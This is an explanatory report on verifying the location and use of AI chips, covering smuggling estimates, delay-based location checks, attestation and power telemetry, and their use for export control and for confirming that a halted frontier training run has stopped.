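# Verifying where AI chips are and how they are used: what governments could learn in real time

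## What location verification is and what an emergency would demand of it

Location verification means confirming where an AI chip physically is after it has been sold. An inspector can do this in person by checking serial numbers in a data center against a list. A trusted server can do it remotely by sending the chip a message and timing the reply. The idea grew out of export control. The United States restricts sales of its best AI chips to China, but smugglers get chips there anyway, and officials want to know which ones have moved. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), presents the technique as a way to deter and catch smugglers.

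The same signals might also help a government that has ordered a company to stop training a powerful AI model and needs to know whether the company has obeyed, but that government would need much more information than the chips' location.

### The chips, and why Washington controls them

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for AI calculations, especially multiplying large grids of numbers. The chips discussed here are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the American company Nvidia. Its H100 is the usual standard of comparison, and its newer B200, from the Blackwell generation, is considerably faster. Training a model means running data through it, measuring the error, slightly adjusting the model's billions of internal numbers, and repeating these steps a very large number of times. A frontier training run, the kind that produces a leading model, takes weeks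 or months.

Suppose a training run needs 10²⁶ operations and one chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ per second, a plausible rate for an H100. A single chip would take about 8,000 years, which is why nobody does this on a handful of chips. A hundred thousand chips would finish in about a month if they never had to wait for one another. In practice they wait constantly. The model is too big for one chip's memory, so engineers split it and the data across many chips, which must exchange results at every step. Fast links between the chips therefore matter almost as much as the chips themselves, and a thousand small buyers with a hundred chips each do not have the equivalent of a frontier cluster, even though the total number of chips is the same.

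Chips are also easier to stop at a border than software or ideas. Since 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers and enforces export controls, has limited access to advanced chips for China and some other countries. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research nonprofit C4ADS, describes the motive as keeping a geopolitical and technological lead. BIS gave a narrower aim for the rule it issued on November 16, 2026, which was to make it harder for companies headquartered in countries of concern to train advanced models on US chips (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

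The US has also loosened its export controls by letting Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind Blackwell. Tang and Tran (2026) concluded in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that these sales would help Chinese firms make up part of their shortage of computing power for frontier training, at least in the short term.

### How officials lose sight of a chip

Diversion means moving a controlled chip to a place or user that its export authorization does not allow. The way companies sell chips makes diversion fairly easy. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, co-author of a chip-tracking study at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Feldgoise pointed out that a chip designer often does not deal with the final user. The chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and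 every handover gives smugglers an opportunity. Factories outside the United States make most of the chips that American firms sell abroad, which makes much of the trade hard for US law enforcement to reach.

The researcher Erich Grunewald described a common chip-smuggling pattern in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia legally imports the goods, relabels them and ships them on to China, and then the shell company vanishes. A shipment might hold anywhere from a handful of GPUs to 10,000.

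BIS has few ways to follow that second journey. US rules require exporters to trace end users down the supply chain, but C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) identifies gaps in enforcement and recommends stricter verification for intermediaries. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Tim Fist recommend that BIS create a duty to notify it of re-exports and changes of ownership. Without such a duty, a chip can change hands abroad without appearing in any US government record.

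Paperwork may reveal little about a chip buyer, as the case of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, shows. Chris McGuire recounts the case in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). In October 2023 the Commerce Department barred sales of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later a newly incorporated Singapore entity took over Megaspeed, and four days after that Nvidia certified the firm as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers and very little money, but it went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips. The sellers needed no license because the buyer was Singaporean on paper. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, maintains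 he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips.

According to Feldgoise, BIS has trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, confessions by companies that broke the rules, and inspections abroad. Fortune (2025) reported that US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in shipments, but only in selected ones already under investigation. BIS is also short of money. Grunewald and Fist put its annual budget for export enforcement at $55 million and the likely profits from just three reported smuggling cases at $140 million.

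### How many chips went missing

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. She does not name its source, but the figure is consistent with *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI, which gives a median of 466,000 chips and a 90 percent interval from 211,000 to 1,086,000. A similar figure, 452,000, is a separate estimate that combines the CNAS model for 2024 with a projection for 2025 by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk. It is measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. Many smuggled chips are faster than an H100, so their total in H100-equivalents is higher than the number of chips.

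| Estimate, median (90% interval) | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | Chips, both years | H100-equivalents, both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch, April 2026 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

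(The medians for single years do not add up to the totals, which is normal for lopsided distributions like these.)

Epoch AI combined two estimates to reach its number. The first starts from known cases of diversion, drawn from indictments and investigative journalism, which total about 157,000 chips. Epoch lowered this figure to account for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The second estimate is based on the number of dealers selling restricted chips in China and the volume each one handles. For 2024, Epoch assumed there were between 38 and 150 dealers, most of them selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It gave more weight to the estimate based on diversion cases.

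The first route depends on the share of smuggling that is detected. The researchers used a median of about 25 percent, within a range from 10 to 80 percent (a footnote puts the top at 60), based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. That is reasonable without better data, but it is not a measurement. Two cases, Megaspeed and an alleged scheme by employees of the server maker Supermicro, also account for more than four fifths of the chips in the known cases, and no court has yet decided either. The rough agreement between the two rows of the table is weak confirmation, because Epoch took parts of its dealer model from CNAS and ChinaTalk built directly on the CNAS figure.

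Smugglers probably moved several hundred thousand chips, and possibly more than a million. According to Tavenner, 450,000 chips have the computing power of one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

As of early December 2026, Washington is trying to close the gap. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that he believes people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*), but CFR's McGuire notes that the hearings did not establish how many. The November rule requires licenses for sales to five more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia. Nvidia will require neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).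 The Chip Security Act, which would require tracking or inventory monitoring of exported chips, is not yet law but is due to be included in the annual defense bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

### A different task: confirming that a run has stopped

All of these measures target chips that have gone, or may go, to the wrong country or customer. Suppose a government concludes that a training run is dangerous and orders the developer to halt it. The chips may be where they should be, in a declared data center belonging to a law-abiding American company. A location check would show no problem whether or not the run had stopped.

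The order might also have to cover more than one country. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes an argument it attributes to the AI developer Anthropic and to many advocates of tight controls: if AI that builds its own successors is dangerous enough to justify speed limits on frontier development, the United States can safely slow down only if China does too. On that view, an official in Washington would want readings from chips abroad as well as at home, including chips that are not officially in the countries where they are located.

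Whatever instrument supplies the reading, the official has six questions to put to it.

1. Where are the chips? To an export investigator the country may be enough. A stop order applies to a facility, and if inspectors are to visit they need an address.

2. How many are there? Chips that report their presence reveal nothing about chips that do not. Press reports cited by Epoch AI credit Megaspeed with importing at least 136,000 GPUs, while Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to some 86,000 across the company's sites. A reading taken from the 86,000 could have been flawless and still have missed 50,000.

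3. Who controls them? One company may own a chip, a second may run the building, and a third may rent the computing power from another continent. In his opening statement on December 3, which Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, published, Senator Tim Scott cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. An official who wants a run stopped has to know which of these parties can stop it.

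4. What are they doing? A critique of chip tracking in Tech Policy Press gives the example of a GPU in a Singapore server, which could be handling regional cloud services for a US company or sitting in a training cluster that an intermediary with ties to China controls. The location is the same in both cases. A stop order raises a similar difficulty at home, because a developer told to stop training would presumably go on serving its existing customers, and those chips would be busy too.

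5. How old is the reading? Training software saves its progress at intervals, so an operator can halt a run and pick it up again later with little loss. Evidence that the chips were idle on Tuesday is evidence about Tuesday.

6. How far can it be trusted? Someone produced the reading, and that someone may be the party under orders. Even visitors on the spot can come away with an incomplete picture. Nvidia's staff did inspect Megaspeed's data centers, and Huang told the senators that they got the impression the company did not want them to look at some of the boxes.

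Export enforcement can still work with poor answers to most of these questions. Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody should expect it to prevent smuggling completely. Its purpose is to find and break up the large rings and so reduce future diversion. A lead that is months old can still help with that. Epoch AI makes the related point that when investigators catch a repeat offender, they also learn about the earlier shipments. In the Megaspeed case, about seventeen months passed between the reported "do not sell" decision in June 2025 and November 23, 2026, when the Commerce Department placed the company on its Entity List of restricted foreign parties. That is slow, but the listing still restricts what Megaspeed can buy next. In the same seventeen months, a developer could have completed several frontier training runs.

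Partial coverage is a worse problem than delay. In export enforcement, finding even a quarter of the diverted chips helps BIS and gives the other smugglers reason to worry. But a stop order can fail if the chips it misses are enough for a frontier training run. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips hold roughly 3 percent of the world's computing power. A monitoring system that covered the other 97 percent would be a great success by the standards of export control, yet the chips it missed would still match the computing power of one or two leading supercomputers. Those chips are probably scattered among many owners, and somebody would have to gather and link them before they could support a frontier run, but the official could not rule that out from the system's reading alone.

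The consequences of a mistake also differ. A false lead about smuggling wastes an inspector's trip. In an emergency, an official who wrongly believes that a training run is continuing may cut off a company that complied, or accuse a foreign government that kept its word. An official who wrongly believes that the run has stopped will end the response while training continues.

The emergency is easier in one respect, because a stop order normally starts with a named developer and a short list of very large buildings, whereas a smuggling investigator starts with a missing chip that could be anywhere in the world. Officials could hope to determine within hours whether the chips in those buildings have stopped running, if they can get inside or get honest data out. It would be much harder to determine whether the developer has copied the saved model to other chips and resumed the run there, because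 officials would need a reliable account of where all the other chips are, which BIS has never had.

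## How a chip proves its identity and its distance from a server

The leading proposal for locating AI chips remotely relies on a secret key inside each chip and a clock on a server. The key shows which chip is answering the server's message. The reply time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server, because no signal travels faster than light. Brass and Aarne developed the scheme for AI chips in their 2024 paper for IAPS, adapting earlier research on checking whether cloud companies kept customers' data in the promised country. They called it delay-based location verification, while other writers call it ping-based, after the short test messages that network engineers send to time a connection.

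A quick reply proves that a chip is near the server, but a slow one may come from a distant chip or from a nearby chip on a bad connection. The scheme is therefore better at confirming that a chip is where it should be than at detecting that it is somewhere else, so several proposals let owners offer the result as evidence. CNAS recommends software that would let an owner prove that a chip is not in China. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the scheme as a low-cost way for owners to show that they still have the chips they bought.

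### One exchange, step by step

In the factory, the manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key and a certificate. The chip uses the key to produce digital signatures. The certificate, which the manufacturer signs, contains a matching public key that anyone can use to check those signatures but not to make them. James Petrie, a chip-security specialist at the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, writes in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that, according to Nvidia's public documents, the secret key is on the die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. Extracting it would take highly specialized tools. The German chipmaker Infineon already uses factory-installed keys so that customers can confirm a chip is genuine, as its head of product security, Erik Wood, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern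 For Chips*.

Once the chip is in a data center, the owner has to set the firewall to let the chip communicate with the landmark servers, because firewalls normally block outside messages. The chip's host computer opens an encrypted connection to a landmark whose address it already has. The landmark generates a large random number, sends it as a challenge and records the time. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result. The landmark records when the result arrives and uses the certificate to check that the right chip signed the right number.

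The number has to be random, because a predictable one would undermine the checks of both identity and distance. Somebody could replay an old signature, or collect signatures in advance and store them on a machine close to the landmark. With a fresh random number, nobody can produce the reply until the challenge reaches the chip.

The landmark's operator then looks the chip up in a registry, which might list each chip's serial number, buyer and declared site. Brass and Aarne compare this to mobile networks checking a handset's identification number against a list of stolen phones. Without a registry, the operator would learn that a particular chip is within a certain distance of Singapore but could not tell whether it belonged there.

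The chip can also measure its own distance from well-known servers. Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus told Semiconductor Engineering that someone can impersonate those servers inside a private data center, so that the chip calculates it is 5 milliseconds from a Google server when it is nowhere near one. The chip therefore needs to authenticate the server as well. A later IAPS implementation document, which sets out seven steps from building the landmark network to repeating the measurements, requires each side to authenticate the other.

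That document also addresses the problem that most GPUs cannot run the exchange by themselves. An ordinary processor (CPU) in the same server handles the network connection for them, and it must be able to pass on the GPU's signed messages but not produce them. If the GPU signs once at the start and the CPU answers all the later pings alone, the landmark has measured its distance from the CPU, not the GPU. Newer products that package the two together reduce this problem because the CPU and GPU cannot be far apart.

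### Which chips can identify themselves

Attestation is a chip's signed statement about its identity and the state of its firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware. Nvidia offers it on its Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, and on Blackwell chips such as the B200. The usual customer is a company that processes sensitive data on rented machines and wants to know that nobody has tampered with them.

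When the customer asks for evidence, the GPU's driver fetches a signed report containing hashes, short codes that the chip computes from each piece of firmware it has loaded. A verifier compares these hashes with Nvidia's published reference values. Intel runs an attestation service that supports the H100 and B200, but it forwards the GPU's report to Nvidia's own verification service and passes on the signed result. A government using this route would rely on Nvidia to determine which chips are genuine.

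NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* extends the check to the switches that connect the H100s inside a server, and compares the layout with the expected one. A verifier can therefore learn something about how chips are linked within one machine, but not about the links between the thousands of machines in a frontier training run.

An ordinary attestation report contains no location, and a customer checking firmware has little reason to care whether the report takes a millisecond or a second. Location checks need an additional function that quickly signs and returns a challenge. Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer, told AI Frontiers that he does not expect this to be much work for Nvidia, because the chips already have the communication hardware. Brass and Aarne thought AMD's chips probably also had a suitable security processor.

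Many other chips, especially consumer and workstation models, have no attestation function that a customer can use. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tried to identify such chips by their physical quirks. Their program maps how long each of a GPU's processing units takes to reach different parts of its memory. On one RTX 5090, a consumer card, the map barely changed during six hours at full load. A simple classifier also told that card from a workstation card without error, but the two were different products with different numbers of processing units. Smugglers' customers buy thousands of copies of the same product, so a verifier would need to tell identical models apart. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for that.

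Their program was more convincing at recognizing the type of chip. A B200 consists of two joined pieces of silicon, and fetching data from the far piece took 30 clock cycles longer. The older V100 showed no such division. A cloud company that billed a customer for a B200 and supplied a V100 would have trouble hiding the difference. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) proposes that physical fingerprints could also back up the secret key on chips that have one, in case somebody extracts it.

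### From delay to distance

Suppose a chip is d kilometers from a landmark in a straight line. The challenge has to travel at least d kilometers and the reply at least d kilometers back, however much the cables wind. At signal speed v, the two journeys take at least 2d/v. The chip also needs some time to receive the challenge and sign it. If p is the shortest time in which it could possibly do so, the round-trip time t must satisfy

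t ≥ 2d/v + p

and therefore

d ≤ v(t − p)/2.

Light travels at about 300,000 km per second in a vacuum and about 200,000 km per second in glass fiber. If p is zero, a round trip of one millisecond means the chip is at most 100 km from the server at the fiber speed, or 150 km at the vacuum speed.

Setting p to zero is always safe, but it can make the distance limit looser than necessary. If the chip takes 5 milliseconds to sign and the landmark subtracts nothing, the limit grows by 750 km at the vacuum speed, which may be enough to take in another country. Subtracting too much is worse, because the chip may then be outside the limit. If the landmark allows 5 milliseconds for signing and the owner finds a way to do it in 2, the calculated limit will be 450 km too short. The landmark can safely subtract only the minimum signing time that the chip's designer can guarantee.

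The calculation requires very few other assumptions. The landmark uses its own clock, so the chip's clock does not need to be accurate. The outgoing and returning messages can take different routes. Congestion and detours can only lengthen t, which enlarges the circle around the landmark and leaves the chip inside it.

Suppose a chip is licensed to a data center in Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, and a landmark server in Singapore receives a valid reply 1.2 milliseconds after sending a request. Even if the signals traveled at the speed of light in a vacuum and processing took no time, the chip would have to be within 180 km. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, and light needs at least 17 milliseconds to get there and back. As long as the secret key is still inside the chip, the reply could not have come from Shenzhen, whatever route, cable or software was used.

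But the reply does not prove that the chip is in Johor, because the circle also includes all of Singapore and the Indonesian island of Batam.

An export investigator who only needed to rule out China could accept a much slower reply. The nearest Chinese province to Singapore is Hainan, a little under 2,000 km away, so a reply within about 13 milliseconds rules it out, and a normal connection from Johor should easily be fast enough. Qingdao, on the Chinese coast, is only about 600 km from Seoul, so a landmark in Seoul would need a reply within 4 milliseconds to rule it out. The Polish city of Gdansk is about 100 km from Kaliningrad in Russia, so a landmark in Gdansk would need a reply within two thirds of a millisecond to rule out Kaliningrad.

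Brass and Aarne tried the method on measured connections between Japan and China. They imagined a Japanese company buying a controlled chip and either installing it in Tokyo or reselling it to a buyer in Shanghai, with the nearest landmark in Osaka. They used one-way times and the speed of light in fiber. The table gives the equivalent round-trip times and adds the limit at the speed of light in a vacuum.

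| Chip and landmark | Round trip | Limit at fiber speed | Limit at vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johor to Singapore (the example above) | 1.2 ms | 120 km | 180 km |
| Tokyo to Osaka (IAPS) | 9.3 ms | 933 km | 1,400 km |
| Shanghai to Osaka (IAPS) | 48.5 ms | 4,848 km | 7,272 km |

At the fiber speed, the Tokyo chip passes because a chip within 933 km of Osaka could not plausibly be in China. The Shanghai chip fails, and the authorities would investigate it. At the vacuum speed, even the Tokyo chip fails, because Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, just inside the circle.

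The choice of speed therefore depends on whom the verifier is worried about. An ordinary reseller will use fiber. A government might in principle use radio or laser links, which are faster, although converting the signal at each end takes time and Brass and Aarne were not sure it would work. If the verifier assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, faster links can't fool the test, but there will be many more false alarms. After experiments with real ping times, Brass and Aarne thought this stricter test might fail to clear chips whose reported location was correct in more than half of cases. An obvious remedy in this example is to put a landmark in Tokyo.

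### Estimating a position

Officials often want a chip's position on a map rather than only a limit on its distance from a server. Estimating that position requires assumptions about how the internet normally behaves.

Internet delay is a rather poor measure of distance. Brass and Aarne traced a message from Moscow to a New York server through Stockholm, Munich and Stockholm again, a route of 11,050 km compared with 7,500 km directly. They also found that the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than the one between Seoul and Bratislava, though Bratislava is about nine times as far away. A single formula for converting delay into distance would therefore wrongly place Shanghai slightly farther from Seoul than Bratislava is.

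The IAPS implementation document uses calibration to convert delays into distances. Each landmark pings the other landmarks, whose distances it knows, and records the delays. The operators use these records to draw a curve that gives a maximum distance for each delay, with about 95 percent of the observations below it. These maximum distances are shorter than the physical limit because real traffic is slower than light in fiber. They are also less certain, because about one observation in twenty came from farther away than the curve allows, even though nobody had tampered with it.

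To locate a chip, several landmark servers each ping it repeatedly, typically 20 times, and keep the shortest round-trip time, which is the most informative because every network disturbance adds delay. Each landmark converts this time into a distance, signs the result and shares it with the others. The chip is probably where the areas within these distances overlap. The recommended method still works if a minority of the landmarks are faulty or compromised. The operators regularly update how times are converted into distances as networks change.

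A chip's owner can manipulate this kind of estimate more easily than a hard limit on distance. Delaying some of the replies shifts the estimated position, by up to 1,000 km in one experiment that Brass and Aarne cite. A fast private line can also distort the estimate, because the calibration assumes ordinary internet routes. With a hard limit, extra delay only makes it harder to confirm that the chip is in an allowed location, and a private fiber line still cannot carry signals faster than light travels in fiber.

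Estimates are still useful, especially for noticing changes. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI hardware policy, suggested to Brass and Aarne that a sudden shift in a chip's usual delay could show that somebody had moved it. The shift could also mean that the data center had changed its internet provider. The implementation document therefore recommends comparing measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only when the readings are consistently suspicious. An official who needs to know the same day whether chips have left a building may have to act on readings that are still provisional under this method.

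### Where the landmarks go and what they cost

A landmark is an ordinary, well-secured server whose location the verifier has confirmed. Brass and Aarne estimated that several dozen would be enough to check that chips were not in restricted countries. North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe would need only a few each, because they are far from China and Russia. In East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia, each landmark would cover one large city or a small region. They count a site as covered if it is farther from the nearest restricted territory than the distance a normal reply would allow.

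A landmark server needs to be near the data centers and directly connected to the internet providers they use. In countries with less developed networks, a message between two local addresses may travel abroad and back, which makes a nearby chip look distant. Landmarks inside China would locate chips there more precisely, but the Chinese authorities could gain access to the servers.

For a stop order, the best place for a landmark would be inside the data center or very close to it. A reply within 0.05 milliseconds would put a chip within 7.5 km of the landmark, assuming the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. Brass and Aarne thought placing landmarks densely might allow checks at the level of a single data center, but this would require servers at several sites in every city of interest, and the chip would have to sign very quickly.

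The estimated cost is small. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmark network would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Transformer reported that the second figure comes from an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each.

In 2024, Brass and Aarne more optimistically estimated that the whole system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. They assumed fewer and much cheaper servers, at $1,500 to $3,000 each to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, and called these numbers extremely tentative. At those prices, fifty servers would cost between $375,000 and about $1.1 million over three years, which is roughly consistent with their total.

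Even $12.5 million is less than a quarter of BIS's annual budget for export enforcement. But these costs are only for producing readings. Investigating the chips that fail the test would cost extra, and many could fail if the test is strict and landmarks are sparse.

Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that the method could take as little as six months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) allows two to four years. It rates the method as highly feasible but describes its precision as relatively low.

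### How accurate it has been

Engineers have made the basic exchange work on Nvidia's H100, in a prototype that Avellar and Grunewald call rudimentary. Nvidia has since developed its own version. According to Transformer, the H100 demonstration used servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial service, as its landmarks. A verifier could therefore rent most of its network instead of building it, which could keep costs down. The demonstration shows that existing chips can answer an authenticated ping, which some industry groups had described as an untested technology. It is much weaker evidence of how the system would perform against an owner trying to defeat it.

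Published accuracy figures mostly come from experiments on ordinary computers. The IAPS implementation document cites an experiment in Europe that located machines to within about 100 km using 80 landmarks, and one in the United States that reached similar precision with 450. Brass and Aarne mention newer algorithms with a median error under 10 km where landmarks are plentiful and well placed, though half of the machines in such a test had errors larger than the median.

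Alpay and Alpay ran a rare test of location checks on rented AI chips, and their results depended heavily on the reference points used. In an early attempt, a server in Sofia, Bulgaria, measured its delay to 30 public reference points around the world. The smallest circle of possible locations had a radius of 3,168 km, and the test could not rule out Reykjavik. For a B200, they instead had 169 probes from RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measuring devices, time their connections to the machine. The nearest probe got an answer in 0.79 milliseconds, so the machine was at most 79 km away in fiber. Together, the probes placed it within 44 km of its claimed site and excluded all eleven false locations tested.

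The same procedure located a V100 only to within 270 km in an area where probes were sparser, though it still excluded all eleven false locations. In the B200 test, one probe reported an impossibly short delay from a distant place, probably because its registered location was wrong. Alpay and Alpay discarded it because it contradicted the other 168, but an official with only three landmarks, one of them wrongly registered, would have found the error harder to identify.

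One weakness of these results is that the probes timed replies from the server's network connection, not from the GPU. Alpay and Alpay recorded the GPU's physical fingerprint separately and tied the two records together in one certificate. That makes either record hard to alter afterwards, but the test did not time a signature that only the GPU could have made. They also calculated the distance limits using the speed of light in fiber. Using its speed in a vacuum would raise the nearest probe's limit from 79 km to about 119 km.

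Supporters of the technique give similar accuracy figures. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the Chip Security Act, says a software update could locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km). CSET's report *Tracking AI Chips*, by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, which Tavenner introduced in October 2026, puts the best accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km). To prove that a chip is within 20 miles, assuming signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, a landmark would need to receive the chip's answer in about a fifth of a millisecond, including the time the chip takes to sign it.

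An error of twenty miles is too large to show which building a chip is in, since many data centers stand close together. Brass and Aarne thought detecting large clusters of chips by location alone would be impractical with an error of more than several kilometers. An official enforcing a stop order would have to get the address from a registry and use the ping to check that it was roughly right.

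### Why satellites and internet addresses do worse

A GPS receiver can be accurate to about 3 meters in good conditions, but data centers are full of metal and radio interference, and satellite signals often fail to get through their walls. The chip would also need an antenna to receive the signals.

The larger problem is security, because civilian GPS signals are unencrypted and a receiver has difficulty telling a false one from a true one. In 2013, researchers from the University of Texas at Austin used false signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course, and the ship's instruments showed nothing wrong. Another team later built a GPS spoofing attack for about $200. *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2025) showed that even services combining satellite, Wi-Fi, cellular and internet-address data can be attacked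 for less than $50. Signing the position with the chip's secret key would not help much, because the signature proves which chip sent the report, but the chip may have calculated its position from false signals.

Some satellite signals are harder to fake. Militaries have encrypted ones, and Europe's Galileo system has begun to authenticate some of its civilian signals. The IAPS implementation document suggests Galileo as a supplement for data centers near a restricted border, where the delay in a chip's replies is least able to show which side the chip is on. Owners would have to install antennas, and Brass and Aarne warn that someone might be able to record and replay even an encrypted signal.

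Network-topology methods infer a device's location from clues such as its internet address, the Wi-Fi networks it can detect and the nearest cell towers. In most cities, phone companies can use these methods to locate a handset to within 50 to 500 meters. A GPU has no radio, and adding one would not be enough. Mike Borza of the chip-design company Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that someone would have to map every fixed transmitter and keep the map current, and that people who wanted to defeat the system could do so easily.

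Checking a chip's internet address requires no radio, but the address is weak evidence of location because a virtual private network can make traffic appear to come from another country. *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads* (Smith, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a draft internet standard, gives this as a reason to move to proofs that rely on keys held in hardware. Brass and Aarne would reserve the simpler methods for companies that have little to gain from cheating and a lot to lose if caught, such as large American technology firms.

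The layout of the network can help investigators interpret a doubtful delay. They can trace the route messages take, look up who operates the address and ask the internet provider about its network. Alpay and Alpay used such evidence to settle on Sofia when their timing measurements alone could not rule out Reykjavik.

Mark Tehranipoor, a hardware-security researcher at the University of Florida, described another technique to Semiconductor Engineering, in which neighboring machines keep pinging one another. If someone removes one, the others detect that it is missing. This cannot show where the machines are, but it could show that a group an inspector once counted is still together, so a smuggler would have to move the whole group to go undetected.

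### Chips that are off or disconnected

A chip can take part in these exchanges only after someone has installed it, powered it up and connected it to a network. Avellar and Grunewald point out that chips cannot answer challenges during shipping and storage, so delay-based verification would not detect a diversion at those stages. This is a serious gap, because smugglers typically re-export chips before anyone has used them. The landmarks' operator would see only that a chip in the registry had never reported, which could also happen if an honest buyer were storing it, for instance while finishing a building.

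Even after installation, the readings depend on the owner keeping the connection open. Once a cluster has the data, it can train a model without an outside connection. The IAPS implementation document proposes requiring owners to report when they sell or retire a chip, so that the authorities could at least identify chips that had stopped responding without explanation.

In an emergency, many chips would stop responding to the location system for legitimate reasons. They would disappear from it if a developer switched them off to obey a stop order, but also if a developer unplugged the network cable and kept training.

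## What chip telemetry could show about use

To learn whether a chip is training a model, serving customers or simulating the weather, an official needs either telemetry (measurements that the chip or its server reports about itself) or readings from a separate instrument, such as a probe on the power cable. A location check cannot provide this information. In recent experiments, researchers could usually recognize training within seconds or minutes, but they worked with at most eight chips at a time or with simulated data centers.

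A training step begins with the forward pass, in which the chips run data through the model. In the backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation, they work out how to adjust the model, and in the optimizer update they adjust it. Serving users, or inference, requires only forward passes. The chips first read the user's prompt (prefill) and then generate the answer piece by piece (decode).

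### Power, utilization, memory and traffic

Power draw is the easiest signal to measure from outside. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as keeping thousands of chips at or near their rated power for days to months, while the load from inference varies at random. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an older study of cloud data centers in which training left about 3 percent of power capacity unused at its peaks and inference left about 21 percent. A busy inference service or a big scientific simulation can also draw a lot of power, so the level alone is weak evidence of which workload is running. The pattern of rises and falls is more useful, because chips training together all compute and then all exchange results, roughly once a second, and the building's power fluctuates with them.

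Utilization, as Nvidia's basic counter measures it, is the percentage of time in which the chip was running anything at all. It separates busy chips from idle ones, which would be enough if a stop order required the developer to shut everything down. It does little to separate training from inference or scientific computing, since any of them can push it close to 100 percent. (Estimates of total computation use a different utilization figure, the share of its top arithmetic speed that a chip actually achieves.)

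Memory activity gives more specific evidence of what a chip is doing. Training usually takes much more memory than serving the same model because it must store gradients and optimizer state as well as the weights. During serving, the speed of generating text (decode) depends mainly on how fast the chip can read its memory, while the speed of processing the prompt (prefill) depends mainly on how fast it can do arithmetic. Scientific programs vary too much to have one typical memory pattern.

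Traffic between chips could show which of them are working together. A frontier training run uses tens of thousands of chips for one job. An inference service of the same size would normally run many separate copies of a model, each on a much smaller group of chips. Large simulations, like training runs, exchange data at every step, so traffic would not rule them out. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests reading this traffic at the network card, which handles the data passing between servers. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the links, partly so that a verifier could confirm which chips belong to a cluster.

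### How well experiments recognize training

Four studies measured how reliably such signals reveal training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used the chips' built-in counters. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe clamped around a chip's power cables. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a similar probe to check whether a chip was doing only what its operator had declared. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated the power draw of a whole facility.

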